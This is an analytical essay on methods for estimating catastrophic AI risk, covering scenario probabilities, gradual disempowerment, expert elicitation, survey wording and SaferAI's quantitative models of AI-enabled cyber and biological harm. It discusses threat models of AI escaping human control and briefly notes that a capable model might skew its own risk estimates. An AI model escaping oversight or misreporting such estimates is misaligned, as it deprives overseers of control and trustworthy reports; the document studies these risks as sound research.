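Suppose a story has ten steps, and each has an 80% chance of happening if the earlier ones have happened. The chance that all ten happen is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%, but a reader who checks the steps one by one will find each of them plausible and will probably think the ending is plausible too. Every added detail can only lower the probability of the whole story, because it is one more thing that might not happen. It still makes the story more convincing, since it supplies a cause and gives the reader something to picture.

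Experts also make the mistake of rating a detailed scenario as more likely than a broader one that includes it. In 1982 the psychologists Tversky and Kahneman asked one group of professional forecasters how likely the United States and the Soviet Union were to break off diplomatic relations the following year. They asked another group about a Soviet invasion of Poland followed by the same break. The second group gave the higher probability, although both events together cannot be more likely than the break alone.

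Scenario writers can reasonably reply that the details of a scenario stand for a range of similar routes to the same outcome. *AI 2027* describes "one of many possible futures", and AI might still escape human control if OpenBrain's spies, dates and model names turn out differently. Whether this reply works depends on what happens when a step fails. The table shows three versions of the ten-step story.

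| Assumption | Chance of the outcome |
|---|---|
| A failed step ends the story | 11% |
| Half the time, something else does the failed step's job | 35% |
| The same, except that one step has a 10% chance and no substitute | 4% |

The reply therefore holds only when the steps most likely to fail have real alternatives that don't all depend on the same unlikely condition. If every route to a takeover requires AI systems to develop goals that conflict with people's, and the chance of that is only 10%, then adding more routes can't raise the chance of a takeover above 10%. Each of RAND's four requirements limits the chance of a takeover in the same way, if the team was right that an AI needs all of them. Modellers of deliberate misuse often define their families of scenarios by actor, target and vector (the route of attack), which at least makes clear what each family includes.

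However, the reply can protect a scenario from almost any contrary evidence. When China's national AI project failed to appear on schedule, Kokotajlo could still reasonably say that events were roughly on track, since the project was not essential to the ending. But if a writer decides which steps were essential only after seeing which ones failed, the scenario can never be shown to be wrong. It would be better to mark the essential steps in advance.

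Multiplying the probabilities of steps can mislead in the other direction, because a sceptic can make any outcome look unlikely by dividing the route to it into more steps. If someone splits an 80% step in two, each half needs a probability of about 89% to leave the total unchanged. Someone who assigns 80% to each half has reduced the probability of the original step to 64% without learning anything.

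### Routes with no first event

Most scenarios have a moment when things start to go wrong, but the one described in *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) may not. The paper argues that economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because they need people. Companies need workers and customers, governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and a culture needs people to create it and pass it on. That need weakens as AI becomes a cheaper or better substitute in each of these roles.

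Competition then makes the process hard to stop. A company that keeps human staff loses business to one that doesn't, and a government that holds back falls behind its rivals. Each change also makes the others harder to resist. For example, people with less economic power have less influence over laws, and if AI also produces most of what they read, they may find it harder to agree on what to change. Eventually people might permanently lose any real influence over their future, even without an attack, a malicious person or a disobedient AI. Grey and Segerie likewise stress that systemic risks can arise without any single AI behaving badly.

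One of the paper's authors, quoted in Imagining the Digital Future's *Mitigating the risk of extinction ought to be an overriding priority*, contrasts gradual disempowerment with a sudden "rogue AI" event like the one in *AI 2027*, and thinks disempowerment and extinction by either route could be more likely than not. Unlike Kasirzadeh's accumulative risk, gradual disempowerment needs no triggering event.

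The argument is strongest on competition, because companies already replace staff when a machine is cheaper. It is weaker on politics. Most children and pensioners do no paid work, yet both groups have legal protection, and pensioners have considerable political influence. Oil states offer mixed evidence. Many depend little on their citizens' taxes and give them little say, but Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil and has remained one. This suggests institutions can outlast the economic conditions that helped create them, at least for some decades. Kulveit and colleagues would answer that Norway still needs Norwegians to run its ministries, courts and police, and that AI might remove that need too.

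Event trees and pathway models handle gradual routes to catastrophe badly. An event tree needs an initiating event, which a gradual route lacks, and a pathway like Chin's has to treat decades of ordinary decisions as one event. The British scenarios represent gradual change better. In Transformation Economy, the AI systems are generally safe, but they have displaced people from most tasks and much of the profit goes overseas. However, the narrative stops in 2030, with a few remarks about 2040, so it doesn't address the key question of whether people could still reverse the trend after that.

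An analyst can describe a slow route to catastrophe by tracking quantities instead of events. Useful quantities might include the share of national income that goes to workers, the share of public revenue that comes from taxing them, and the share of important decisions that officials could still overrule in practice. It is hard to say at what level recovery becomes impossible, but without such a level, the scenario describes a worrying trend and doesn't explain what would make it an existential catastrophe.

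## Eliciting judgements from experts

Because there are no past AI catastrophes to count, analysts usually have to ask experts how likely a scenario is. Touzet and colleagues recommend using a formal procedure, training the experts to express uncertainty as probabilities, and choosing a varied panel so that individual biases partly cancel out. The procedure matters because the same experts can give very different estimates depending on how analysts ask the questions and combine the answers.

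### Four procedures

The simplest procedure is a survey that each person answers once and alone. It can reach thousands of people, and no famous colleague can sway the answers. But if someone misreads a question, the analysts will probably never find out.

The Delphi method collects judgements over several rounds. Experts give ratings and reasons anonymously, see what the rest of the group wrote, and may then revise their ratings. This can remove disagreements that arose only because experts understood a definition differently. It can also lead experts to move their ratings towards the middle just to match the group, so agreement after several rounds is weaker evidence than agreement among experts who never saw each other's answers.

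The IDEA protocol is named after its four steps: investigate, discuss, estimate and aggregate. Experts study the evidence and each make a private first estimate. They then discuss their reasons in a small group, to clear up ambiguities and share evidence, and make a second private estimate. They don't have to agree, because the analyst combines the final estimates mathematically.

*Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial of the protocol in a two-hour online workshop. Experts estimated how likely a criminal group would be to succeed in creating malware with an AI model's help, assuming that a given test problem was the hardest the model could solve. The five problems had taken the fastest human teams between 7 minutes and five and a half hours. For each problem, the experts had seven and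 a half minutes to read and estimate, five to discuss, and two and a half to revise. They put the chance of success at 30–35% with the models of the time and 40–65% with a model that could solve the whole set of tests.

Every expert began with the same baseline, a 25% chance of success without AI, which professional forecasters had estimated in another study. A shared baseline makes the answers easier to compare, but it probably also pulled them towards 25%.

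The workshop also shows how fragile a small panel is. Of the 20 people invited, 11 accepted, but two of those could not attend and two left halfway through, so only seven answered every question. Murray and colleagues discarded the answers of two experts after talking to them and confirming that they had misread the question, whereas in a large anonymous survey those answers would have stayed in the average.

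Roger Cooke's method, published in 1991, weights experts by their performance on test questions. The questions come from the experts' own field, and the analyst knows the answers but the experts don't. For each question, the experts give a low, a middle and a high value, which they think the true answer has a 5%, 50% and 95% chance of falling below. Over 20 questions, a well-calibrated expert should have about one true answer below the low value, nine between the low and middle values, nine between the middle and high values, and one above the high value. An expert's calibration score is the probability that a well-calibrated expert would do at least as badly by chance. The two experts below are invented.

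| | Below low | Low to middle | Middle to high | Above high | Calibration score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal | 1 | 9 | 9 | 1 | 1 |
| Expert A | 2 | 8 | 8 | 2 | 0.62 |
| Expert B | 5 | 5 | 4 | 6 | 0.00001 |

Expert B is badly overconfident, since 11 of the 20 correct answers fell outside B's ranges when only two should have. The analyst multiplies each expert's calibration score by a second score that rewards narrow ranges, because a well-calibrated expert could still give ranges too wide to be useful. The product is the expert's weight, but analysts usually give no weight to anyone whose calibration score falls below a cut-off. Calibration scores can differ by a factor of thousands, while scores for narrowness usually differ by much less, so B can't make up for poor calibration by giving narrow ranges.

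Suitable test questions are hard to find for AI. An expert who predicts next year's AI test scores well might still be poor at estimating the chance of a million deaths by 2030, and there are no past AI catastrophes to test people on. Neither the 2026 Delphi study nor the AI Impacts surveys of researchers weighted experts by performance.

### From many answers to one number

Suppose three experts put the probability of a catastrophe at 0.1%, 1% and 20%. Their mean is 7%, and their median is 1%. Some forecasters prefer the geometric mean of the odds. The odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so 20% becomes 0.25. The analyst multiplies the three odds together, takes the cube root and converts the result back into a probability:

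(0.001 × 0.0101 × 0.25)^(1/3) ≈ 0.0136, or about 1.3%

The three methods also react differently when one expert changes their mind.

| Estimates | Mean | Median | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1%, 1%, 20% | 7.0% | 1% | 1.3% |
| 0.1%, 1%, 40% | 13.7% | 1% | 1.9% |
| 0.001%, 1%, 20% | 7.0% | 1% | 0.3% |

The mean depends almost entirely on the most worried expert's estimate. This is reasonable if one of the three is right and the analyst has no idea which, because a one-in-three chance that 20% is correct contributes nearly seven percentage points. The geometric mean makes more sense if all three have seen the same evidence and are as likely to be ten times too high as ten times too low. But it is very sensitive to tiny estimates, and a single answer of 0% makes the result zero. The median ignores extreme answers, which limits the influence of a confused respondent but can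 also exclude the judgement of the one expert who has noticed something important.

### The 2026 Delphi study

Saeri and colleagues ran their Delphi study in three rounds, in September, October and November 2025. A panel of 272 experts from 37 countries considered the 24 subdomains of the MIT taxonomy, and 214 of the experts completed every round. Each expert rated severity only for risks in their own areas of expertise, so the number of raters ranged from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency.

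For each risk, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, according to how likely they thought each level was by 2030. They did this for two scenarios: "business as usual", in which companies and governments would add no new measures against AI risks, and "pragmatic mitigations", in which they would make cost-effective efforts to reduce them. Between rounds, experts saw charts of the group's answers and the comments explaining them. The form already contained each expert's earlier answers, which saved time but may have discouraged people from changing their minds.

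The table lists the five risks with the highest mean severity. As before, a catastrophe means more than a million deaths or harm that the study treats as comparable. Brackets contain 95% confidence intervals.

| Risk | Mean severity (1 to 5) | Catastrophe by 2030, business as usual | With pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% [16.9, 26.4] | 12% |
| Competition between developers or states | 3.49 | 16.6% [12.0, 21.6] | 7% |
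| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% [15.1, 27.5] | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 3.47 | 18.0% [12.1, 24.8] | 11% |
| False or misleading information | 3.44 | 12.8% [8.9, 18.1] | 5–10% |

Mean severity is a poor guide to catastrophe because it also reflects ratings in the middle of the scale, and the means for these five risks differ by only 0.05 points. AI that pursues its own goals is not among the five, but the panel gave it about a 17% chance of catastrophe under business as usual. That is higher than the panel's estimate for false information and about the same as its estimate for competition.

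The intervals show how much the panel's average might change with a different set of similar experts. They don't measure how far the average is from the truth. The percentages are also means, so they don't show whether the panel was divided. A mean of 21.5% could come from a group in which everyone says 21.5%, or from one in which a quarter say 80% and the rest say 2%. Saeri and colleagues found that the experts disagreed sharply about how much probability to give the top level, so the published figures may be well above what a typical panellist believed.

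Experts estimated that, under business as usual, 18 of the 24 risks had at least a 10% chance of causing catastrophe. With pragmatic mitigations, five stayed above 10%. Dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, and environmental harm were each at 12%. Concentration of power was at 11%, as was rising inequality and unemployment. The estimates for dangerous capabilities and competition fell furthest, by about 10 percentage points each. The experts may think these risks are easier to reduce, or the estimates may have fallen further because they started higher. The team described the mitigations in one sentence to avoid steering the experts, so one may have pictured voluntary tests and another strict laws.

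Even with mitigations, the experts' estimates gave every risk at least a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe. That is hard to believe, because the list includes AI that works less well for some groups than others. It also includes the welfare of AI systems, which the severity scale didn't cover and many experts found hard to rate. Psychologists have found in other settings that people who divide points among several boxes tend to spread them too evenly, so part of that 5% may come from the design of the form.

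The team also asked the whole panel to choose the three risks that worried them most. Random choices would have given each risk 12.5%.

| Risk | Share of experts who chose it |
|---|---|
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 26.8% |
| Concentration of power | 23.5% |
| Disinformation and influence at scale | 22.1% |
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.6% |
| Loss of a shared sense of reality | 21.6% |

Competition and false information are missing from this list, although both ranked in the top five for severity. Overreliance on AI ranked eighth for concern but 20th for severity. The rankings probably differ partly because everyone could choose any risk as a top concern, but only people with relevant expertise rated its severity. Some respondents may also have been thinking of harms that the severity scale measures poorly, such as a gradual weakening of social ties.

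The panel agreed more on other questions. Experts judged that users and the general public were the most vulnerable to nearly every risk, and that governments and developers of general-purpose models were the most responsible for addressing these risks. They rated information, finance and national security as the most exposed sectors. Better evidence could settle disagreements about who is exposed, but disagreements about responsibility are partly moral. For example, experts can know what a cloud-computing company does and still disagree about whether it should be held responsible for what its customers build.

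Saeri and colleagues acknowledge several reasons to be cautious about the probabilities. People could nominate themselves for the panel, and those who volunteer for a survey on AI risk are probably more worried than average. Experts rated their own subjects, which may have pushed the probabilities up further, since people often specialise in a risk because they think it is serious. The top severity level also covers harms that may not be equally bad. The team did not test anyone's forecasting skill, and in earlier research, subject experts often gave extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than superforecasters did (generalists with a measured record of answering short-range questions unusually accurately).

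### Why the 18 probabilities cannot be combined

It is tempting to turn the 18 figures into one number, the chance that at least one of these catastrophes happens by 2030. If the risks were independent and each had exactly a 10% chance, the calculation would be simple:

P(at least one) = 1 − 0.9¹⁸ ≈ 85%

Using the published figures for the five most severe risks raises this to about 91%. But if the less likely catastrophes happened only when the most likely one did, the chance of at least one would equal the largest single figure, about 21%. If the catastrophes tended to occur in different futures, the chance would be higher than under independence and could approach 100%.

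The chance of at least one catastrophe is probably well below 85%, because the risks share causes. Suppose there is a 20% chance that governments and companies lose control of AI development, and that each of the 18 catastrophes has a 50% chance of happening if they do and no chance if they don't. Each catastrophe then has a 10% probability, but the chance of at least one is only about 20%.

The categories also overlap. A biological weapon made with a model's help would count under both dangerous capabilities and weapons, and a single global crash could pass the $100 billion threshold for losses under several headings.

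Saeri and colleagues did not ask the experts how likely it is that at least one of the 24 risks will cause a catastrophe by 2030, and they warn readers not to infer from the 18 figures that such a catastrophe is likely. They could have found out what the experts thought by adding one question.

### How wording changes the answer

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, surveyed AI researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. Its *FAQ* still listed the 2024 results as "coming soon" in October 2025, and its blog had no post about them by May 2026, so the latest published round is from 2023. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports that 2,778 people took part in that round, all of whom had recently published at one of six leading AI research venues.

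The team often gave different versions of a question to randomly chosen groups, so any large difference in the answers should come from the questions, not the people.

| What varied | One version | Another version |
|---|---|---|
| Machines outperform people at every task, or in every occupation | 50% chance by 2047 | 50% chance by 2116 |
| For machines that outperform people at every task, respondents give a year for each probability, or a probability for each year | 50% chance within 17 years | 50% chance within 34 years |
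| AI causes extinction or similar disempowerment in any way, or because people can't control it | Median 5% | Median 10% |

An occupation is made up of tasks, so machines that could do every task better and more cheaply could presumably do every job. Yet the two dates are 69 years apart. The questions also differed in other ways. Only the question about tasks told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption, and only the one about occupations came after questions on specific jobs, such as surgeon and truck driver. Grace and colleagues say they don't know what accounts for the gap, but quoting only one of the dates leaves out most of the uncertainty.

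The extinction result is odder. Loss of control is only one way AI could cause extinction, so answers to the narrower question should have been lower, but their median was higher in both 2022 and 2023. Tversky and Kahneman's forecasters made the same mistake when a stated cause made an outcome seem more likely. But the effect may be smaller than it looks from the medians. 47% of respondents gave more than a 10% chance on the broad question, and 51% did on the narrow one. Many people answer in round numbers, so a small shift in opinion can move a median from 5% to 10%.

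A median can also stay the same when other parts of the distribution change. Between 2022 and 2023, the mean probability that respondents gave to an "extremely bad" long-run outcome, such as extinction, fell from 14% to 9%, and the share who gave it at least 10% fell from 48% to 38%. The median was 5% in both years.

The number format may affect answers even more than the question's wording. The organisers of the 2022 forecasting tournament ran a separate experiment in which they gave people examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of death by lightning, and asked for answers in the form "1 in X". Estimates of the chance of extinction were nearly a million times lower than with the usual format. AI Impacts replies that someone who thinks the probability is tiny would write 0% or 1% in an ordinary survey, not 5%, and that researchers who have thought a lot about the subject give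 similar or slightly higher numbers. This reasonably supports the view that respondents mean roughly what they write, but it doesn't show that their estimates are accurate, and AI Impacts itself treats the figures as rough guesses.

Critics have also suggested that worried researchers are more likely to take the survey. AI Impacts has better evidence against this than most surveys do. It wrote to about 20,000 authors individually with an invitation that did not mention risk, and 15% responded. Of those who answered any question, 95% reached the end. Among people who had given little or no thought to the effects of smarter-than-human machines, the median probability for extinction or similar disempowerment was still 5%, so the result is probably not due to people with a special interest in the subject. It is unclear how much of the 5% is literal extinction, because the question also covered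 "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", and some respondents' comments mentioned outcomes other than extinction.

Differences in wording make it hard to track opinion from one survey to the next. In 2023, 35% of the respondents AI Impacts asked said that slower AI progress would make them most optimistic about humanity's future. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) describes a new survey in which more than half of AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. Part of the rise could come from the change of question, since the first was about the speed that would make people most hopeful and the second was about what should happen to the most advanced AI. Researchers may well also have become more worried during three years of rapid progress.

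Experts' answers can be misreported even when the question is clear. The Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel of experts what share of the panel would choose "rapid" as the best description of AI progress at the end of 2030. The average answer was 23%, which the Institute reported as a 23% chance of rapid progress. A critic objected in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025). The objection is correct, because an expert who was certain of moderate progress could still expect 23% of the panel to choose "rapid". The Institute later corrected the wording.

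### When opposing experts debate

If experts disagree because they have misunderstood one another, a long discussion should bring them closer together. The Forecasting Research Institute tested this in an adversarial collaboration among 22 people, some worried about AI and others sceptical (Rosenberg et al., *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*, 2025). The worried group, all subject experts, put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptics, mostly superforecasters, put it at 0.12%.

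The participants exchanged arguments and searched for cruxes, which are questions that would be answered by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds about the longer term. Neither group moved much towards the other. They expected the answer to one of the best cruxes to narrow the 20-percentage-point gap between them by only about one point. Much of the disagreement therefore seems to rest on assumptions that a few years of evidence won't settle, although there were only 22 participants and other groups might have behaved differently.

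This disagreement makes it hard to summarise a panel's views in a single number. The mean of the two groups' estimates is about 10%, and the geometric mean of the odds gives 1.7%, but neither figure is close to what either group believes. The mean also depends on whom the organisers invite. It would be 18% with nine worried experts for every sceptic, and about 2% with the proportions reversed.

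## Turning scenarios into numerical estimates

Most of the surveys described so far asked experts for the probability of a whole catastrophe. To build a risk model, researchers break a scenario into smaller quantities, collect an estimate of each, and calculate the total. Experts then don't have to judge everything at once, and readers can see which quantities the total depends on.

Murray and colleagues, at the French non-profit SaferAI, published a six-step method of this kind in December 2025. It treats risk as a product:

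expected harm per year = attempts per year × probability that an attempt succeeds × harm per success

For deliberate misuse, "attempts per year" is split into the number of attackers and the number of attempts each one makes, because AI could attract new attackers or let existing ones work faster.

### SaferAI's six steps

The analyst first chooses scenarios by combining an actor, a target and a vector. For cyberattacks, the team's lists gave 560 combinations, from which they kept those that were plausible, historically common and likely to change with AI. This favours familiar attacks, which the team accepted because they were looking only 12 months ahead. Experts had suggested to them that an AI agent might itself become an attacker, and about seven months later AI agents broke into Hugging Face. This suggests that past patterns may not be a reliable guide even over 12 months, although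 one incident doesn't show that new kinds of attack make up much of the total.

The second step is to divide each scenario into parts that an expert can estimate and join them with the AND and OR gates of a fault tree. Small parts are easier to match to a particular AI capability, but each division can leave out routes that an expert would have allowed for in an overall judgement. Two experts may also picture different ways of completing the same part, in which case their combined estimates would not correspond to any real attack.

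Next, the analyst estimates the risk without AI, using historical records, case studies and expert review. To test the review, the team falsified three of the 12 probabilities they sent to one expert, who objected to all three. This is encouraging, but they tested only one reviewer. Jackson and colleagues expect baselines to become harder to establish, because attackers increasingly use AI in ways that outsiders can't easily see.

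The fourth step is to choose indicators of what an AI model can do. The team uses benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks, because anyone can cheaply run them on each new model. Trials with human participants are more informative, but they take longer and their results go out of date quickly.

Experts then use the IDEA protocol to estimate how the indicators change each parameter. They do this for about five tasks of increasing difficulty, as in the team's earlier malware workshop, each time assuming that the task is the hardest the attacker's model can solve. A single scenario can take an expert up to a month of part-time work.

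The last step is Monte Carlo simulation. A computer draws a value for every parameter from the ranges the experts gave, calculates the total, and repeats this thousands of times. The spread of the totals shows how uncertain the estimate is. In each run, all the values come from the same expert, so that person's optimism or pessimism affects the whole calculation.

### How small increases multiply

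Suppose an attack has three steps, all of which must succeed, and each success causes $1 million of harm. The numbers are invented.

| | Without AI | AI helps with each step | AI also increases attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts per year | 100 | 100 | 150 |
| Chance of success at each step | 30% | 45% | 45% |
| Chance that all three succeed | 2.7% | 9.1% | 9.1% |
| Expected harm per year | $2.7 million | $9.1 million | $13.7 million |

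Raising the chance of success at each of the three steps from 30% to 45% more than triples the risk, because 1.5 × 1.5 × 1.5 is about 3.4. If attempts also rise by half, the risk is about five times as high. But if AI helps with only one step and attempts stay constant, the risk rises by only half, so the estimate depends heavily on whether AI helps throughout an attack or leaves a bottleneck.

The estimate also depends on how finely the analyst divides the attack. If she splits each step in two and experts again say that AI makes every step 1.5 times as likely to succeed, the estimated risk rises more than elevenfold, although nothing about the AI has changed. To be consistent, the experts would have to give a factor of about 1.2 for each half-step, but people who answer dozens of questions separately may not notice this.

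### What uncertainty and dependence do

Now suppose the experts can say only that each step has between a 30% and a 60% chance of success, with every value in that range equally likely.

| The three probabilities | Average chance that all succeed | Middle 90% of results |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly 45% each | 9.1% | No spread |
| 30–60%, varying independently | 9.1% | 5–15% |
| 30–60%, rising and falling together | 10.1% | 3–20% |

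Each input varies by a factor of two. When the inputs vary independently, a high value for one often offsets a low value for another, so the middle 90% of results spans a factor of three. When they rise and fall together, it spans a factor of more than six. The second case is probably closer to the truth for AI. Jackson and colleagues note that an AI model good at one part of an attack tends to be good at the others, yet most current risk models assume that inputs are independent.

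Dependence between the steps themselves can matter even more. Suppose half of all attackers are skilled and succeed at each step 80% of the time, while the rest succeed 10% of the time. The average success rate across all attackers is 45% at each step. But the chance that an attacker completes all three steps is about 26%, almost three times the 9.1% that comes from multiplying the averages, because anyone who gets through the first step is probably skilled.

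The SaferAI team deals with this by asking for the probability of each step given that the attackers have completed the one before. In this example the correct answers are 45%, 72% and 79%, which multiply to 26%. An expert who forgets the condition and answers 45% each time will underestimate the attackers' chance of success by nearly two-thirds.

The calculation omits other kinds of dependence. Murray and colleagues don't model the likelihood that easier attacks will attract more attackers. Touzet and colleagues point out that attackers also learn from failure, so a model that assumes the same chance of success on every attempt will underestimate the chance that one eventually succeeds.

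*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) proposes handling such links with fuller Bayesian networks, diagrams in which each factor's probability depends on the factors that influence it. An analyst can update the whole network when new evidence arrives. SaferAI uses a simple version. Larger networks are difficult because a factor with ten yes-or-no influences can need 1,024 separate probabilities, and experts would have to guess most of them.

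### Nine models of cyberattacks

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, applied the method to nine scenarios, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states. They used two benchmarks: Cybench, a set of 40 problems from hacking competitions, and BountyBench, a set of 40 real software flaws. They compared attackers with no useful AI to attackers with the best AI of October 2025, which could solve 55% of Cybench and 12.5% of BountyBench. They also considered a hypothetical AI that could solve everything in both.

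Expected annual losses rose in seven of the nine scenarios with the AI of October 2025, most in amateur phishing. Losses were considerably higher still with the hypothetical AI. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact increases for decisions, so the direction of the results is more useful than their size.

Expected losses fell in the other two scenarios, espionage and ransomware against large companies. One reason given was that AI tools might mislead skilled attackers or slow them down. But part of the fall came from how the estimates were made, so the result alone doesn't show that AI makes espionage less harmful. The original ranges for some parameters had a long tail of high values, and the new ranges were narrower and more symmetrical, which lowered the average.

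The increases came from AI raising the number of attackers in some scenarios, and their chance of success or the damage per attack in others. The number of attempts per attacker was never the largest factor, partly because more attempts bring a greater risk of being caught. This variation is a problem for safety policies that rely on one capability test, since a test of technical skill would miss an AI whose main effect was to attract more criminals.

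### Language models as estimators

Nine human experts estimated only one of the nine scenarios, ransomware against a small company. For the other eight, the team instructed Claude Sonnet 4.5 to give estimates as five different security specialists. One human expert then checked the results for implausible values.

On the shared scenario, the language model's probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average, but its estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage per attack, were up to 70% lower. Because these quantities are multiplied together, halving the human figures for attackers, attempts and damage would give an eighth of the total, even if every probability were the same. The human experts' estimates of the increase in total risk were sometimes more than ten times the language model's, so the published results for the other eight scenarios may be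 too low.

The language model also sometimes estimated a lower risk for an AI that could solve harder problems, which makes little sense because that AI could solve the easier ones too. The humans also made mistakes. One gave a figure three times lower than the baseline, apparently without noticing, and another gave the same answer at every level of difficulty.

The simulated experts agreed with one another more than the human experts did, but this is weak evidence that they were right. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) found a similar pattern on a much broader question. The models' average estimate was 10.2%. The middle 90% of models answered between 3.5% and 15.8%, while the middle 90% of 1,321 AI researchers answered between 0% and 70%. Language models learn from much of the same text, so their answers are less independent than they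 appear. Jackson and colleagues add that using AI to estimate AI risks is circular, and that a more capable model might skew its answers if it understood their purpose.

### Two readings of one benchmark

Disagreement among human experts can be informative when they explain it. The malware workshop that Murray and colleagues reported in March 2025 used problems from Cybench. The experts' estimates rose from the 25% baseline to 40–65% for a model that could solve the whole benchmark. If AI improved each step of a three-step attack in that proportion, the total risk would rise between fourfold and eighteenfold.

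Much of that range came from a disagreement between the workshop's two discussion groups. One group thought that many criminals have limited technical skills, so an AI that could solve hard competition problems would help them a lot. The other thought that competition problems are neat and isolated, unlike the messy work of developing real malware, and that few criminals know how to use AI well.

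For the fourth of the five problems, the three people who answered in the first group initially estimated 40%, 55% and 60%. After discussion, they gave 55%, 60% and 60%. The two who answered in the second group both ended at 33%. Discussion brought the first group's estimates closer together but left a wide gap between the groups, so the organisers would have reported a consensus if they had run only one group.

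The groups disagreed about what the competition problems measure, so adding more of them to the benchmark would not settle the disagreement. Murray and colleagues recommend uplift studies, in which researchers compare how people perform with and without AI.

### Forecasts of biological risk

Analysts have much less historical data on biological risk. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) contrasts this with cybersecurity, where experts can draw on decades of incident data, and concludes that expert judgement has to supply the main estimates of biological uplift.

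The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 leading generalist forecasters. Respondents estimated the chance of a human-caused epidemic killing more than 100,000 people in 2028, and how that chance would change under various conditions.

| Condition | Median expert's estimate for 2028 |
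|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to synthesise influenza | 1.25% |
| The same, with safeguards on AI models and on orders of synthetic DNA or RNA | 0.4% |

Most participants expected AI to match the virologists only after 2030. The Institute then found that OpenAI's o3 model had done so by April 2025. Taken literally, this means the median expert's estimate should have been 1.5%, five times the figure they gave.

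But the jump to 1.5% assumes that an AI that does well on a written test can also help people in a laboratory, and later evidence casts doubt on that. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, describes a randomised trial with 153 novices, run by the non-profit Active Site. Over eight weeks, one group attempted laboratory tasks with the internet alone, and the other also had language models from mid-2025. Before the results came out, 77 experts and superforecasters predicted how many novices would complete all three core tasks.

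| Novices who completed all three tasks | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Median forecast, whole panel | 12% | 27% |
| Median forecast, virologists | 30% | 40% |
| Median forecast, superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The virologists knew the most about the work but made the least accurate forecasts. Forecasters had expected too little of AI in the written test and too much in the laboratory, so correcting only the first error would exaggerate the risk. However, the trial is only weak evidence that AI gave no help at all. With two groups of roughly equal size, the percentages correspond to about five successes in one and four in the other, so a few more would have changed the result. The AI models were also much less capable than those of late 2026.

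After seeing the results, the panel lowered its median estimate of the risk of a major human-caused outbreak in 2028 from 0.3% to 0.2%. Its definition of a major outbreak was slightly wider than the earlier study's because it also counted outbreaks that cost at least $1 trillion. The panel said the risk would rise to 0.7% if a future trial found that AI made novices five times as likely to succeed. Parry and colleagues describe this as roughly a doubling. The risk rises less than the novices' success rate because the laboratory tasks are only part of what an outbreak would require, and because the forecast includes accidental releases, which may not involve novices.

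*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* reaches a comparable estimate using a different method. It assumes that AI enables an extra 10% of science graduates to synthesise a virus as complex as influenza, and also helps them plan an attack. The annual chance of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker then rises from 0.15% to 1.0%, which the paper equates to 12,000 additional expected deaths a year. Six experts and five superforecasters who reviewed the work gave similar medians, with wide uncertainty. This is mildly reassuring, but reviewers are likely to stay close to an estimate they have read.

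### What the models leave out

Murray and colleagues intend their method for cyberattacks, CBRN weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control. They don't claim that it works for diffuse harms that build up over time, such as disruption of the labour market. The risk equation uses the number of attempts and the probability of success, but nobody attempts to cause mass unemployment, so an analyst can't estimate either quantity. Gradual disempowerment falls outside the method for the same reason.

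Loss of control is also hard to estimate as an increase over a historical baseline, because a world without AI has no risk of losing control of AI. The analyst has to estimate the whole risk instead.

The cyber study narrows the scope further by counting only economic harm, although an attack on a hospital or power grid could kill people. It assumes that attackers can get around an AI model's safeguards, which raises the estimates, and that defenders don't respond with new measures, which probably raises them too. Other choices lower the estimates, such as leaving out ways for attackers to succeed that nobody listed, which is equivalent to deleting Kaplan and Garrick's "other" category.

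The method also handles rare extreme losses poorly. If 99 attacks cost $1 million each and one costs $1 billion, the average loss is about $11 million. An expert who pictures a typical attack and answers $1 million underestimates that average by about 90%. Murray and colleagues recommend modelling such extremes separately, which is particularly important for catastrophic risk.

### False precision and useful disagreement

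A figure such as 1.5% looks like a measurement even when it comes from a chain of guesses. Touzet and colleagues, who favour numerical estimates, warn that people tend to give numbers, especially precise ones, too much weight. Participants in the workshop that Jackson and colleagues organised doubted that more detailed models were worth building while the data were so poor, because the detail could create "a false sense of accuracy".

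Murray and colleagues reply that vague words are worse. Two experts can agree that AI "significantly" increases a risk when one means a 10% increase and the other means a tenfold increase. Numbers let them see where they differ. The bioterrorism estimate, for example, implies that an average epidemic would kill about 1.4 million people. Someone who thinks 200,000 is more realistic can accept every probability in the paper and still lower the estimate of extra deaths from 12,000 a year to 1,700.

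They also argue that numbers can be checked. If a model predicts a tenfold rise in damage and recorded losses stay flat, something in the model is probably wrong. The laboratory trial tested one assumption about biological risk directly, and forecasters changed their minds. The overall risk estimate is much harder to test, because a decade without a major human-caused epidemic is nearly as likely at an annual risk of 1.5% (86%) as at 0.3% (97%).

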